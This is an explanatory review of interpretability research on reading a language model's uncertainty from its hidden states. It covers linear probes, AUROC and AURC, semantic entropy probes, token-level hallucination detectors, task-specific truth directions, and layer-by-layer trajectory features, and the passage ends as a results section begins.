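# Measuring a language model's internal uncertainty: single-state probes and tracking during generation

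## What is being measured and what would count as showing it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its wrong answers are often as fluent as its right ones, so researchers look for other signs that an error is likely. They can use the probabilities the model assigns to every word it might write next, or the network's internal states, which are the numbers it computes on the way to those probabilities. Some studies of internal states train a small classifier, called a probe, on a single state. Others track how the state changes through the network's layers or as the model writes. Researchers also use these methods to study whether an answer comes from a passage in the prompt or from what the model learned in training.

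A high score in a study of a model's internal uncertainty can mean several things, because "uncertainty" can refer to more than one quantity and a signal can be present in a network without affecting what the network computes.

### How a model writes, and where its hidden states are

The models are decoder models, the type behind most chat systems. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 runs.

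Within a run, every token position starts out as a vector (a list of numbers) and goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which transforms what is already at the position. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what attention and the MLP add at layer $\ell$. The running sum at one token position is the residual stream, and its value after layer $\ell$ is the token's hidden state at that layer, $h_\ell$. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

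A study of a language model's "internal state" has to specify the layer and the token, because a single answer produces many hidden states. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the open model that is the main subject of *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026), has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers. A 200-token answer from it produces about 5,600 hidden states, not counting those for the prompt. Examining these states could reveal more than the output does, because the residual stream contains information beyond the next-token predictions, according to earlier work summarised in *What do your logits know?* (2026).

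### What "uncertainty" can refer to

The cheapest quantity to compute is token entropy, the spread of the model's probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. It is 0 when one token has all the probability. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the model gives a probability of 0.25 each to "Paris", "The", "It" and "France" as the first token of its reply. Each term contributes 0.5, so the entropy is 2 bits, as high as for a blind guess among four options. But the four openings continue as "Paris.", "The capital is Paris.", "It is Paris." and "France's capital is Paris." All of the spread is in the phrasing, and the answer is certain. Semantic entropy, the spread of sampled answers over different meanings, would be zero here.

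Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and puts 0.99 on "Sydney" and 0.01 on "Canberra". Token entropy is about 0.08 bits and semantic entropy is just as low, but the answer is wrong. Both entropies describe the model's own distribution, not whether its answer is correct. Estimating the probability of being wrong requires a set of answers that someone has marked right or wrong. A common stand-in is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the model's top choice. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) use it as their baseline in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* and note the known problem that it often stays high when the prediction is wrong.

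A measure of confidence can also differ from a measure of error, because a model's confidence can change while its answer stays correct. Mishra and colleagues gave Qwen four versions of a kinetic energy problem that mentions the area of the laboratory floor, with floors of 10, 20, 40 and 80 square metres. Qwen correctly answered 36.0 joules every time, but the log-probability of that answer was 1.03 nats (units of natural logarithm) lower with the largest floor than with the smallest, so its probability fell to a little over a third of its former value.

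Uncertainty can also be divided by cause. A model may be uncertain because it lacks the fact a question asks for, or because the question has no single answer, as with "How tall is the tower?" when nobody has said which tower. Researchers call the first epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty. More training data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, but only a better question helps with aleatoric uncertainty. Eusebi and colleagues use multiple-choice questions because fixed options remove most of the freedom in wording and interpretation, leaving gaps in knowledge as the main source of error. Their results therefore don't necessarily apply to free text, where both types occur together.

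Context reliance, a separate quantity, is the degree to which an output depends on text in the prompt rather than on parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training. If a passage in the prompt gives Melbourne as the capital of Australia, an answer of "Melbourne" suggests reliance on the passage, and "Canberra" suggests reliance on parametric knowledge. The model may be highly confident in either case. If the passage gives Canberra, an answer of "Canberra" could come from either source, so one has to change the passage and see whether the answer changes, or find a signal inside the network that distinguishes the two.

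### Linear probes and AUROC

A linear probe turns one hidden state $h$ into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training the probe changes only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, not the language model. To build a probe for errors, a researcher collects many answers, records a hidden state for each, labels each answer right or wrong, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ matches the labels as closely as possible. For example, if the hidden state has just two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, and the probe has weights $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the sum is 1 and the probe returns 0.73. The probe in effect measures how far the state lies along one direction, which is why researchers refer to a "direction" for truth or for confidence.

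Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if a probe gives two wrong answers error scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers scores of 0.6 and 0.1, a wrong answer can be paired with a right one in four ways. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of those pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75.

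AUROC is useful because it doesn't reward a probe for exploiting imbalanced labels. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), one label was positive for only 17% of hidden states on average in LLaMA 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. A probe that always returned "negative" would be right 83% of the time there, but its AUROC would be 0.5. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example above leaves it at 0.75, so a high AUROC does not mean that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of error. A related measure, AURC, averages the error rate of the remaining answers as a system discards its least confident ones.

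### Two meanings of "dynamic"

A probe on one hidden state, or on an average of several, is a static measurement. Papers describe their measurements as dynamic, or as following a trajectory, in two largely unrelated senses.

In the first sense, the text is fixed. The model is about to produce one token, and the researcher follows the state at that position from layer to layer within a single forward pass. Eusebi and colleagues argue that very different paths can lead to similar final hidden states. One path may build up steadily while another reverses direction late. They trace the running sum of the MLP outputs, $s_\ell = m_1 + \dots + m_\ell$, at the last token of the prompt. This sum leaves out the contributions of attention, so it traces only part of the residual stream's path.

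In the other sense, a researcher takes a reading at each token as the model writes. This requires one run of the model per token and produces a time series. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) treats uncertainty as a trace along the model's written reasoning and uses the shape of the trace to predict whether the final answer is correct.

A probe on a whole sequence may beat a single-token probe merely because it has more hidden states to work with, rather than because it tracks changes in uncertainty during generation. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares a probe on one token position, a probe on several fixed positions joined end to end, and a probe on the whole sequence of code tokens. The second probe partly tests this explanation because it is static but also uses several hidden states.

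### Four claims of rising strength

Having found a signal, a study may claim any of the following.

1. The signal is decodable: a trained probe can recover it from hidden states.
2. It adds to what the output probabilities already show.
3. It changes during generation in step with an independent measure.
4. The model uses it.

Researchers can easily shift between these claims because a verb like "encodes" can express the weakest or the strongest of them. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) used language models to annotate 185 claims from papers on model internals, and judged that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method behind them allows. The figure fell to 47.0% under a more lenient coding of conventional phrases. They present this as a finding about vocabulary, not about the soundness of the underlying results.

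Testing decodability requires held-out data, and how that data is split matters. Mehrafarin and Konstas took their hidden states from written chains of reasoning, which averaged about 197 tokens for LLaMA, and states from the same chain are very similar. A random split would have put near copies of the test states into the training set, so they split by question to ensure that no probe was tested on a chain it had seen in training. Pooling different types of problem can also inflate a probe's score. Mishra and colleagues tested an already trained probe on 15 new groups of physics problems and got an AUROC of 0.820 overall, but only 0.667 to 0.6875 within each type of problem. A probe could gain part of that difference just by telling the types apart.

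Even on properly held-out data, a probe's accuracy may depend more on what the probe itself has learned than on what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this concern in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an earlier language model, for parts of speech, then built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary got a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They called the gap between the probe's accuracy on the two tasks selectivity.

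| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate. But the MLP does nearly as well when the labels are random, so its 97.3% is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Control tasks remain standard advice, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the same formula. However, they work best for properties of single words. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov 2021, cited as 2022 in later papers), a review, points out that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Whether an answer is wrong depends on the whole answer, so researchers often shuffle the labels instead and check that the probe's score drops sharply.

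Showing that a probe's signal adds to the output probabilities requires comparing the probe, on the same items, with a strong baseline computed from those probabilities. The baseline should be trained on the same labels as the probe, because if it is only a raw entropy value, part of any gap is due to training. Mishra and colleagues therefore fitted a classifier on token entropy with the same labels. Both predictors estimated whether an irrelevant detail would lower the model's confidence in the right answer by at least 0.5 nats. The probe on hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.760 and the entropy classifier 0.727. After scoring both on many resamples of the problem groups, the researchers describe them as on par. The signal is thus decodable in Qwen, and a classifier on the words of the prompt did clearly worse, at 0.651. But with only 135 groups of problems in the comparison, it is still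 unclear whether the hidden state holds much information that token entropy lacks.

Testing whether a probe tracks changes in uncertainty during generation requires a second measure that does not come from the same hidden states. One candidate is the outcome distribution, which is the probability of each final answer when the model is restarted many times from a given point in its text. If the probe's reading and the outcome distribution jump at the same sentence, that is evidence of tracking. A plain correlation over the whole text is much weaker evidence, because two unrelated quantities will correlate if both drift downwards as an answer nears its end. Predicting the final result is not enough either, because each text has only one final result, and probe readings that predict it well may still be wrong about the uncertainty halfway through.

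### Showing that the model uses a signal

None of the evidence so far bears on the fourth claim. Belinkov's main objection to probing was that the probe and the model are separate systems, so the model's original task plays no further part once someone has extracted the hidden states. Suppose a small network computes whether a number in the prompt is greater than 10. Its first layer writes two values into the residual stream, the number itself in slot A and the length of the prompt in slot B. Its second layer computes the answer from slot A and does not use slot B. A probe will recover the prompt's length perfectly on held-out prompts and will pass any control task, yet changing the value in slot B would never change the answer. A network that has learned many tasks may well carry such values, since a value that is unused in one task can matter in another, and a confidence signal could be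 one of them.

Testing whether a signal affects a model's behaviour requires changing the signal and observing the behaviour. Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to hidden states during generation, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation removes a component or a direction from the computation. A component may be an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention part. Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the state that lies along it, $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\hat{w}$, where $\hat{w}$ is the direction scaled to length 1. Interchange, which many papers call activation patching, replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another.

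Steering can push a model into states it would never reach by itself. Joshi and colleagues point out that successful steering identifies a control handle but doesn't show that the model ordinarily computes with that direction. Interchange uses states that the model produced itself. Mehrafarin and Konstas took hidden states from runs in which the model reasoned step by step and put them, one at a time, into a run that asked for the answer directly. Everything else was fixed, so any change in the answer had to come from the transplanted state. But the experiment replaces the whole state at once, so it doesn't identify which part of the state's contents caused the change.

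Ablation looks like the most direct test, and there is a real example of something like the idle slot B. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer networks to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could recover the nesting depth, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, yet removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy. Blocking only the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Even here, "decodable but unused" slightly overstates the result, since further interventions suggested that the depth directions help compute where attention goes.

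*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a more general reason to be careful with such null results. Suppose a network writes the same value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe relies on the first copy. Ablating that copy leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one trained on the altered states recovers $y$ from the second copy, and so might the network. In small sequence models, Jiang found that refitted probes regained their original accuracy in every case he checked. He then removed direction after direction until no linear probe beat chance. In two pretrained models, this lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while deleting random subspaces of equal size lowered it by less than 0.03. The models relied for most of their task performance on representations that had seemed unused when only one direction was removed. An ablation with no effect therefore supports the claim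 that a representation is unused only if a refitted probe also fails, and an ablation with a large effect should be compared with a random removal of the same size.

The intervention must also target the signal in question. Mishra and colleagues disabled four attention heads at layer 16 of Qwen, and the model's sensitivity to irrelevant details disappeared on a panel of 20 problem groups, while random changes of equal size did almost nothing. This is good evidence about the heads, but not that the model uses the direction their probe found at layer 18, which they did not remove in that experiment. Patching needs controls as well. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of models' explanations of their own decisions, transplanting a state visibly altered the explanation, but the result failed the control for whether the specific cue under study was responsible.

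The four claims are in order of strength, but a signal can meet the strongest without meeting the weaker ones. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about features on a similar six-level scale and warn that a higher level does not always imply the lower ones. In their example, two on-off features share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. No linear probe can account for more than half the variance of either feature, but a simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly if they are rarely on together. Something similar happens in trained models, though perhaps not often. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf in which steering changed the output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model even though three decoders, one of them nonlinear, had failed to recover the answer.

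## Reading uncertainty from a single hidden state

Semantic entropy is a useful warning sign of a wrong answer, but it takes a lot of computation, usually sampling ten answers to each question and checking which of them mean the same. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, point out that the number of checks grows with the square of the number of answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, introduced a probe that estimates from one hidden state whether ten sampled answers would differ in meaning, so the sampling and checking are needed only to train the probe.

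### From ten answers to one label

For each training question, Kossen and colleagues had the model generate an answer by taking its most probable token at every step, and stored a hidden state from that run. They then sampled ten more answers from the model's probabilities. A second model, which classifies whether one sentence follows from another, sorted the ten into clusters. Two answers share a cluster if each follows from the other, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" go together, while "Sydney" goes in a separate cluster.

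The entropy comes from the sizes of the clusters:

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_j \frac{c_j}{N} \ln \frac{c_j}{N}$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of answers in cluster $j$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose six of ten answers to the question about Australia's capital mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The three terms are 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230, so the semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed in meaning.

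Ten samples give only a rough estimate of entropy. If a model gives a second answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time, and the estimate will then be 0 instead of 0.20. Ciosek and colleagues get more from each sample by also using the probability the model gave to the sampled text. Using 59% as many samples, their estimator detected hallucinations (fluent statements that the model made up) as well as the original method.

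Kossen and colleagues then labeled each entropy "high" or "low", using the threshold that minimizes the total squared distance between the entropies and their group's mean. An entropy's label therefore depends on the rest of the dataset. If five questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.90, 1.83 and 2.03, the best threshold puts 0.90 in the low group. But 0.90 falls in the high group if the other four entropies are 0, 0, 0 and 0.33.

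The last step is to train a logistic probe to predict the label from the stored hidden state. The labels come entirely from the model's own behaviour, so nobody has to mark answers right or wrong.

### Which hidden states work

Kossen and colleagues tested short answers from four models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. A probe on the last token of the answer predicted the entropy label with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and later layers generally did better. For full-sentence answers from two 70-billion-parameter models, the best layers were more often in the middle. They suggest that the last layers mostly serve to predict the next token, which in a long answer often depends on grammar rather than the fact in question.

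The probe scored only slightly lower on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A system could therefore decline to answer after a single run of the network. This result also rules out the explanation that the probe picks up hesitant wording in the answer. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found something similar for correctness. Using hidden states from the first output token of six models, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) predicted with about 75% accuracy whether the answer would be right. The gain over always guessing the more common label varied by model. On trivia questions, the classifier reached 75.9% for LLaMA 3 8B, against a baseline of 69.9%, and 78.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B, against 56.7%.

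A probe that works before the answer begins may be responding to the type of question. Kossen and colleagues found a likely case in BioASQ, a set of biology questions, where the probe for Llama-2-7B scored very highly even in the earliest layers. BioASQ is the only one of their datasets with many yes/no questions. Answers to these have little room to differ in meaning, so a probe could do well just by recognising the question type.

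To test whether the probe follows entropy itself, the researchers added to each trivia question a passage that made the answer easy to find. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although the probe had been trained without passages. The questions were the same with and without the passages, so their topic and form cannot explain the drop. But anyone who read a passage could have predicted that its question had become easier, so the test doesn't show that the probe detects something particular to Llama.

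### Entropy or correctness as the label

Earlier probes for errors used correctness as the label. Kossen and colleagues also trained these "accuracy probes" and compared them with entropy probes at predicting wrong answers. On tasks in the training data, accuracy probes predicted errors better for Llama-2-7B in most layers and on three of the four datasets. Across all models, however, the two performed about equally, with average differences ranging from 0.020 AUROC in favour of accuracy probes to 0.028 in favour of entropy probes. On tasks absent from the training data, entropy probes did better for every model, by 0.022 to 0.105.

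Entropy probes predict errors on new tasks better than accuracy probes do, even though only the accuracy probes are trained with correct answers. Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is that entropy is a property of the model, while correctness is partly a property of the world, so the hidden state should carry more information about entropy. In support of this, they found that entropy probes predicted entropy considerably better than accuracy probes predicted accuracy. The other is that an accuracy probe may learn facts about its training set, for example that the model is bad at one subject, which don't help on other tasks. The entropy probes still predicted errors less well than sampling ten answers did, so they lost some of the information in the samples.

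### A reading at every token

A long answer can mix true and false statements, so a single label for the whole answer makes little sense. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead labelled individual details such as names, dates and citations. They asked models for long, detailed answers and had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet look up each detail on the web. They counted a detail as hallucinated if Claude found it unsupported or could not find enough information about it. These labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with them on 84% of 50 details. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the procedure caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details.

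Their linear probe reads the hidden state of every token at a layer about 95% of the way through the network. A detail's score is the highest score among its tokens, because an error is often confined to a few of them. For instance, only the "02" in "born in 2002" may be wrong. The main tests used two Llama models, and smaller tests on Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models gave similar results.

| Test set | Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
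|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
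| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

On long answers, the probe led by more than 0.1 AUROC in every test, including on medical questions, which were not in its training data. On short answers from the smaller model, plain token entropy did better than the linear probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUROC on short ones, while probes trained only on short answers were about 0.10 behind on long ones.

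Obeso and colleagues raised the LongFact scores to 0.894 and 0.905 by also training LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the layers below the probe. But the adapters change the hidden states that the probe reads, so the higher scores are weaker evidence about what the original model represents.

The linear probe is trained and the entropies here are raw values, which explains part of the gap between them. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examined a similar gap in a task where models verify answers. It found that most of the probes' advantage was already available in the margin between the model's own output scores, and that the main problem was a misplaced threshold. For example, suppose a model gives right answers a margin of 3 in favour of "correct" and wrong answers a margin of 1. Accepting everything above 0 would accept every wrong answer, but a threshold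 of 2 would separate the two groups. Internal probes still had an advantage of 0.008 to 0.076 AUC over the best correction that used only the outputs.

To measure how a model's uncertainty changes during generation, a researcher has to estimate one quantity repeatedly, such as the chance that the final answer is right. Running a probe at every token doesn't do this, because the scores can concern different claims. In the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1868 and married in 1895", where the correct year of birth is 1867, the probe might return uncertainty scores of 0.1 at "Warsaw", 0.8 at "1868" and 0.1 at "1895". These scores concern her birthplace, her year of birth and the year she married, so the rise from 0.1 to 0.8 doesn't show that the model became less sure of anything.

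The probe also scores each token's hidden state separately, using the same weights and none of its earlier scores, so shuffling the stored hidden states would not change any state's score. Each hidden state does contain information about earlier text, but the training labels mark only which details are false, not when the model became unsure.

An alarm can use each token's score without measuring how the scores change. Obeso and colleagues' program stopped the answer and printed "I don't know" as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold. Without the alarm, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered, but reducing hallucinations by a worthwhile amount also removed about half of the correct answers.

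### Directions that differ from task to task

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained a correctness probe on each of seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. The probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. This is evidence against one general signal for "this answer is wrong", because if models had one, probes trained on different tasks should find roughly the same direction.

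The directions also differed when Azizian and colleagues compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs were below 0.5, but the pair that transferred best, two sets of general-knowledge questions, was above 0.7. More similar directions tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower similarities between the directions for science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions, with no pair above 0.31 in any of five models.

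Calling directions with cosines of up to 0.5 "orthogonal" overstates how different they are, because two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A low cosine also doesn't prove that the underlying signals differ. Suppose a model stores its uncertainty $u$ together with some topic information $t$, as $h = (u + 3t,\ t)$. In a dataset with only one topic, $t$ is constant and the probe can use the weights $(1, 0)$. In a dataset with many topics, it needs $(1, -3)$ to cancel $t$. The cosine between these two directions is only 0.32, although both probes read the same $u$.

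The transfer experiments are better evidence, because in this example a probe trained on varied topics would work everywhere. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh, and performance still fell substantially. Neither allowing any weighted combination of the other six directions nor using a larger nonlinear probe closed the gap. When they trained a single probe on all seven tasks, it performed nearly as well as the specialised ones. But so did a probe made by adding up the seven separate directions, as one would expect if each direction mostly affects its own task. A general probe like this can be useful, but it seems to be a collection of task-specific rules, with none for a task it wasn't trained on.

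A cautious threshold doesn't solve this problem. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep probes from accepting more than 30% of wrong answers on a new task. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in a fifth of cases. A much stricter method lowered the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

Some of these local rules may not concern the model's knowledge. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes a model that is weak in history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that has learned to recognise history questions will wrongly predict an error on a question about Lincoln. It will still score well on a typical test set, because the model gets most history questions wrong. A control task like the one Hewitt and Liang used on ELMo would not reveal this flaw, because a question's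 subject is a real property of the text, and the hidden state encodes it.

### When another model does the reading

To test how much a probe depends on the knowledge of the model that wrote the text, researchers can use hidden states from a different model that reads it. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (October 2026) had one model read text written by another and trained classifiers to find the token where each hallucination begins. In their most informative test, SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, read answers written by the larger Mistral-7B. They scored the classifiers by PR-AUC, which is roughly the share of flagged tokens that are real onsets, averaged over thresholds. Guessing would score 0.005 because onsets are rare. The best classifier on SmolLM2's states scored 0.242, and the best on Mistral's own states scored 0.221.

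This comparison doesn't fully support the paper's title. The test set contained 57 onsets, and the researchers trained each classifier from one random seed. The best two classifiers were also sequence models, which combine the states of many tokens. With the classifier that used one token at a time, the closest to a static probe, Mistral's own states did better, by 0.172 to 0.130. Still, a much smaller model that had not written the text came close to Mistral and did far better than chance.

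*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), from the same month, uses far more data. It trains a linear probe to detect whether an answer contains claims that the supplied passages don't support. An observer model reads the passages, the question and the finished answer, and the probe uses the average of the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the answer. With four different observers, the AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 answers from six writer models. Leaving a writer out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02. Some of the score comes from pooling writers that hallucinate at very different rates. When each writer's answers were scored separately, the probe on the largest observer averaged 0.857, compared with 0.894 on the pooled answers.

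The observer's state just before the answer was almost useless, with an AUROC of about 0.52, unlike in the experiments by Kossen and colleagues. The dataset pairs each prompt with answers from all six writers, and this state is identical for all of them, so the signal must come from reading the answer. The result is weaker evidence about questions that a model answers from memory, because here everything needed to judge the answer is in the text. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test probes on the writers' own states, so it is unknown how much worse an outside reader does on this task.

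Two other studies provide evidence on answers from memory. Obeso and colleagues had each of their five models read long answers written by the others. The probes with adapters typically had an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of their score on the model's own text. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own states with probes on other models' states and on an embedding model, which turns text into a vector and writes no answers. On full sets of mathematics questions, the model's own states had no advantage. On factual questions, they had a small advantage over the embedding model, and in two of three models they did about as well as other models' states.

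These results challenge the claim that a probe reads the writer's own uncertainty. An outside reader receives only text from the writer. If its hidden states predict the writer's errors just as well, the probe on the writer may also be using information available to any reader. Most readers would guess that a model is more likely to be wrong about the population of a village in 1911 than about the capital of France. On a test set full of such contrasts, a probe on either model would achieve a high AUROC, even if the writer's hidden state didn't reflect gaps specific to the writer's knowledge.

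The outside reader may succeed by drawing on what it learned in its own training. Models learn from much the same text, so if one model is unsure of a date, another probably is too. The outside probe might then be reading the reader's uncertainty, which happens to match the writer's. Some results from Obeso and colleagues fit this account. Larger models were better readers, and every reader did worse on text from larger writers, perhaps because those writers stated true facts that the reader hadn't learned. (The larger readers also had larger adapters, which may explain part of their advantage.) If this account is right, the writer's hidden states may still encode its uncertainty, but a high AUROC on an ordinary test set can't show that they do.

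Better evidence would come from questions on which the models differ. If one model knows the population of the village and another doesn't, the question is equally difficult for both, so a probe can be right about both models only if their states reflect what each one knows. A related test compares two answers by the same model to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison early in the models' written reasoning. Once the baseline included the question's difficulty, hidden states added little to predictions across questions, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation, though an outside reader might also be able to tell the answers apart by comparing the two texts.

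*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) may provide the best evidence that probes read something belonging to the model that wrote the answer. Lu collected cases in which a model misjudged its own answer, either endorsing an incorrect one or rejecting a correct one. Directions fitted to correctness labels often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. In all four models tested, a direction for self-judgement transferred between mathematics and factual recall, but a direction for correctness did not. This fits the earlier finding that entropy probes, which also learn from the model's own behaviour, transfer better than accuracy probes. These results suggest that many "correctness" probes read the model's opinion of its own answer. A probe that does so will miss the errors that the model is confident about.

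## Following one prediction through the layers

A model's output probabilities can look the same whether a confident answer is right or wrong. Eusebi and colleagues tried to distinguish the two cases by tracking how the network reaches its answer. They gave models four-option questions and followed the running sum of MLP outputs across the layers at the last token of the prompt. They focused on MLPs because earlier research had linked them to storing and recalling facts.

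### Turning layers into a path

Each MLP output $m_\ell$ is a step, and the running sum $s_\ell$ is the position after $\ell$ steps. A step consists of thousands of numbers, so the researchers reduced each layer to eleven features based on angles and relative lengths.

| Group | Features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Depth distribution | 2 | How long each step is, and how much of the total path length lies behind it |
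| Local shape | 3 | Whether a step continues in the direction of the previous step, or of the running sum |
| Relation to the endpoint | 5 | Whether a step, or the running sum, points towards the final sum |
| Efficiency | 1 | How direct the path has been so far |

Three of the formulas are:

$$\text{curvature} = 1 - \cos(m_{\ell-1}, m_\ell)$$

$$\text{update-state alignment} = \cos(m_\ell, s_{\ell-1})$$

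$$\text{cumulative coherence} = \frac{\lVert s_\ell \rVert}{\sum_{k \le \ell} \lVert m_k \rVert}$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is a vector's length. If the first two steps are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, their sum is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, while their individual lengths add up to 7. The coherence is therefore 5/7, or about 0.71. A straight path would have a coherence of 1.

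A third step of $(-3, 0)$ is at a right angle to the second, so the curvature is again 1. But the third step also cancels part of the running sum, $(3, 4)$. Its alignment with that sum is −0.6, and the coherence drops to 4/10.

The eleven features overlap considerably. Curvature is 1 minus another feature in its group, and four of the five endpoint features express the cosine between a step and the final sum in different ways.

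A logistic regression combines the features into a probability of error. It takes each feature at every layer twice, once as it is and once multiplied by the probability of the model's top answer, so that a sharp turn can count for more when the model is confident. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, which gives about 600 inputs, compared with about 100,000 numbers in the hidden states. During training, a penalty pushes many of the weights to zero, and the nonzero weights indicate which features matter at which depth.

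### Scoring a system that may decline to answer

Eusebi and colleagues use AURC as their main score. To compute it, one sorts the answers from most to least confident and finds the error rate of the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on. AURC is the average of these error rates:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the share of errors among the $k$ most confident of $n$ answers. Suppose a model gives four answers and only the third most confident is wrong. The error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is 0.146. If the most confident answer is the wrong one instead, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.521.

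Even in the best case, with the wrong answer last, the AURC would be 0.0625. AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as the order of the answers, so comparing AURC values makes sense only for the same model on the same questions. The researchers multiply AURC by 100, so the first example scores 14.6 points.

### Results for nine models

The nine models came from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each answered 10,000 questions from each of five datasets. These covered general knowledge (MMLU), reading comprehension (CosmosQA), everyday situations (HellaSwag), choosing a reply in a conversation (HaluDial) and choosing a summary of a document (HaluSum). The researchers held back a fifth of each dataset for testing.

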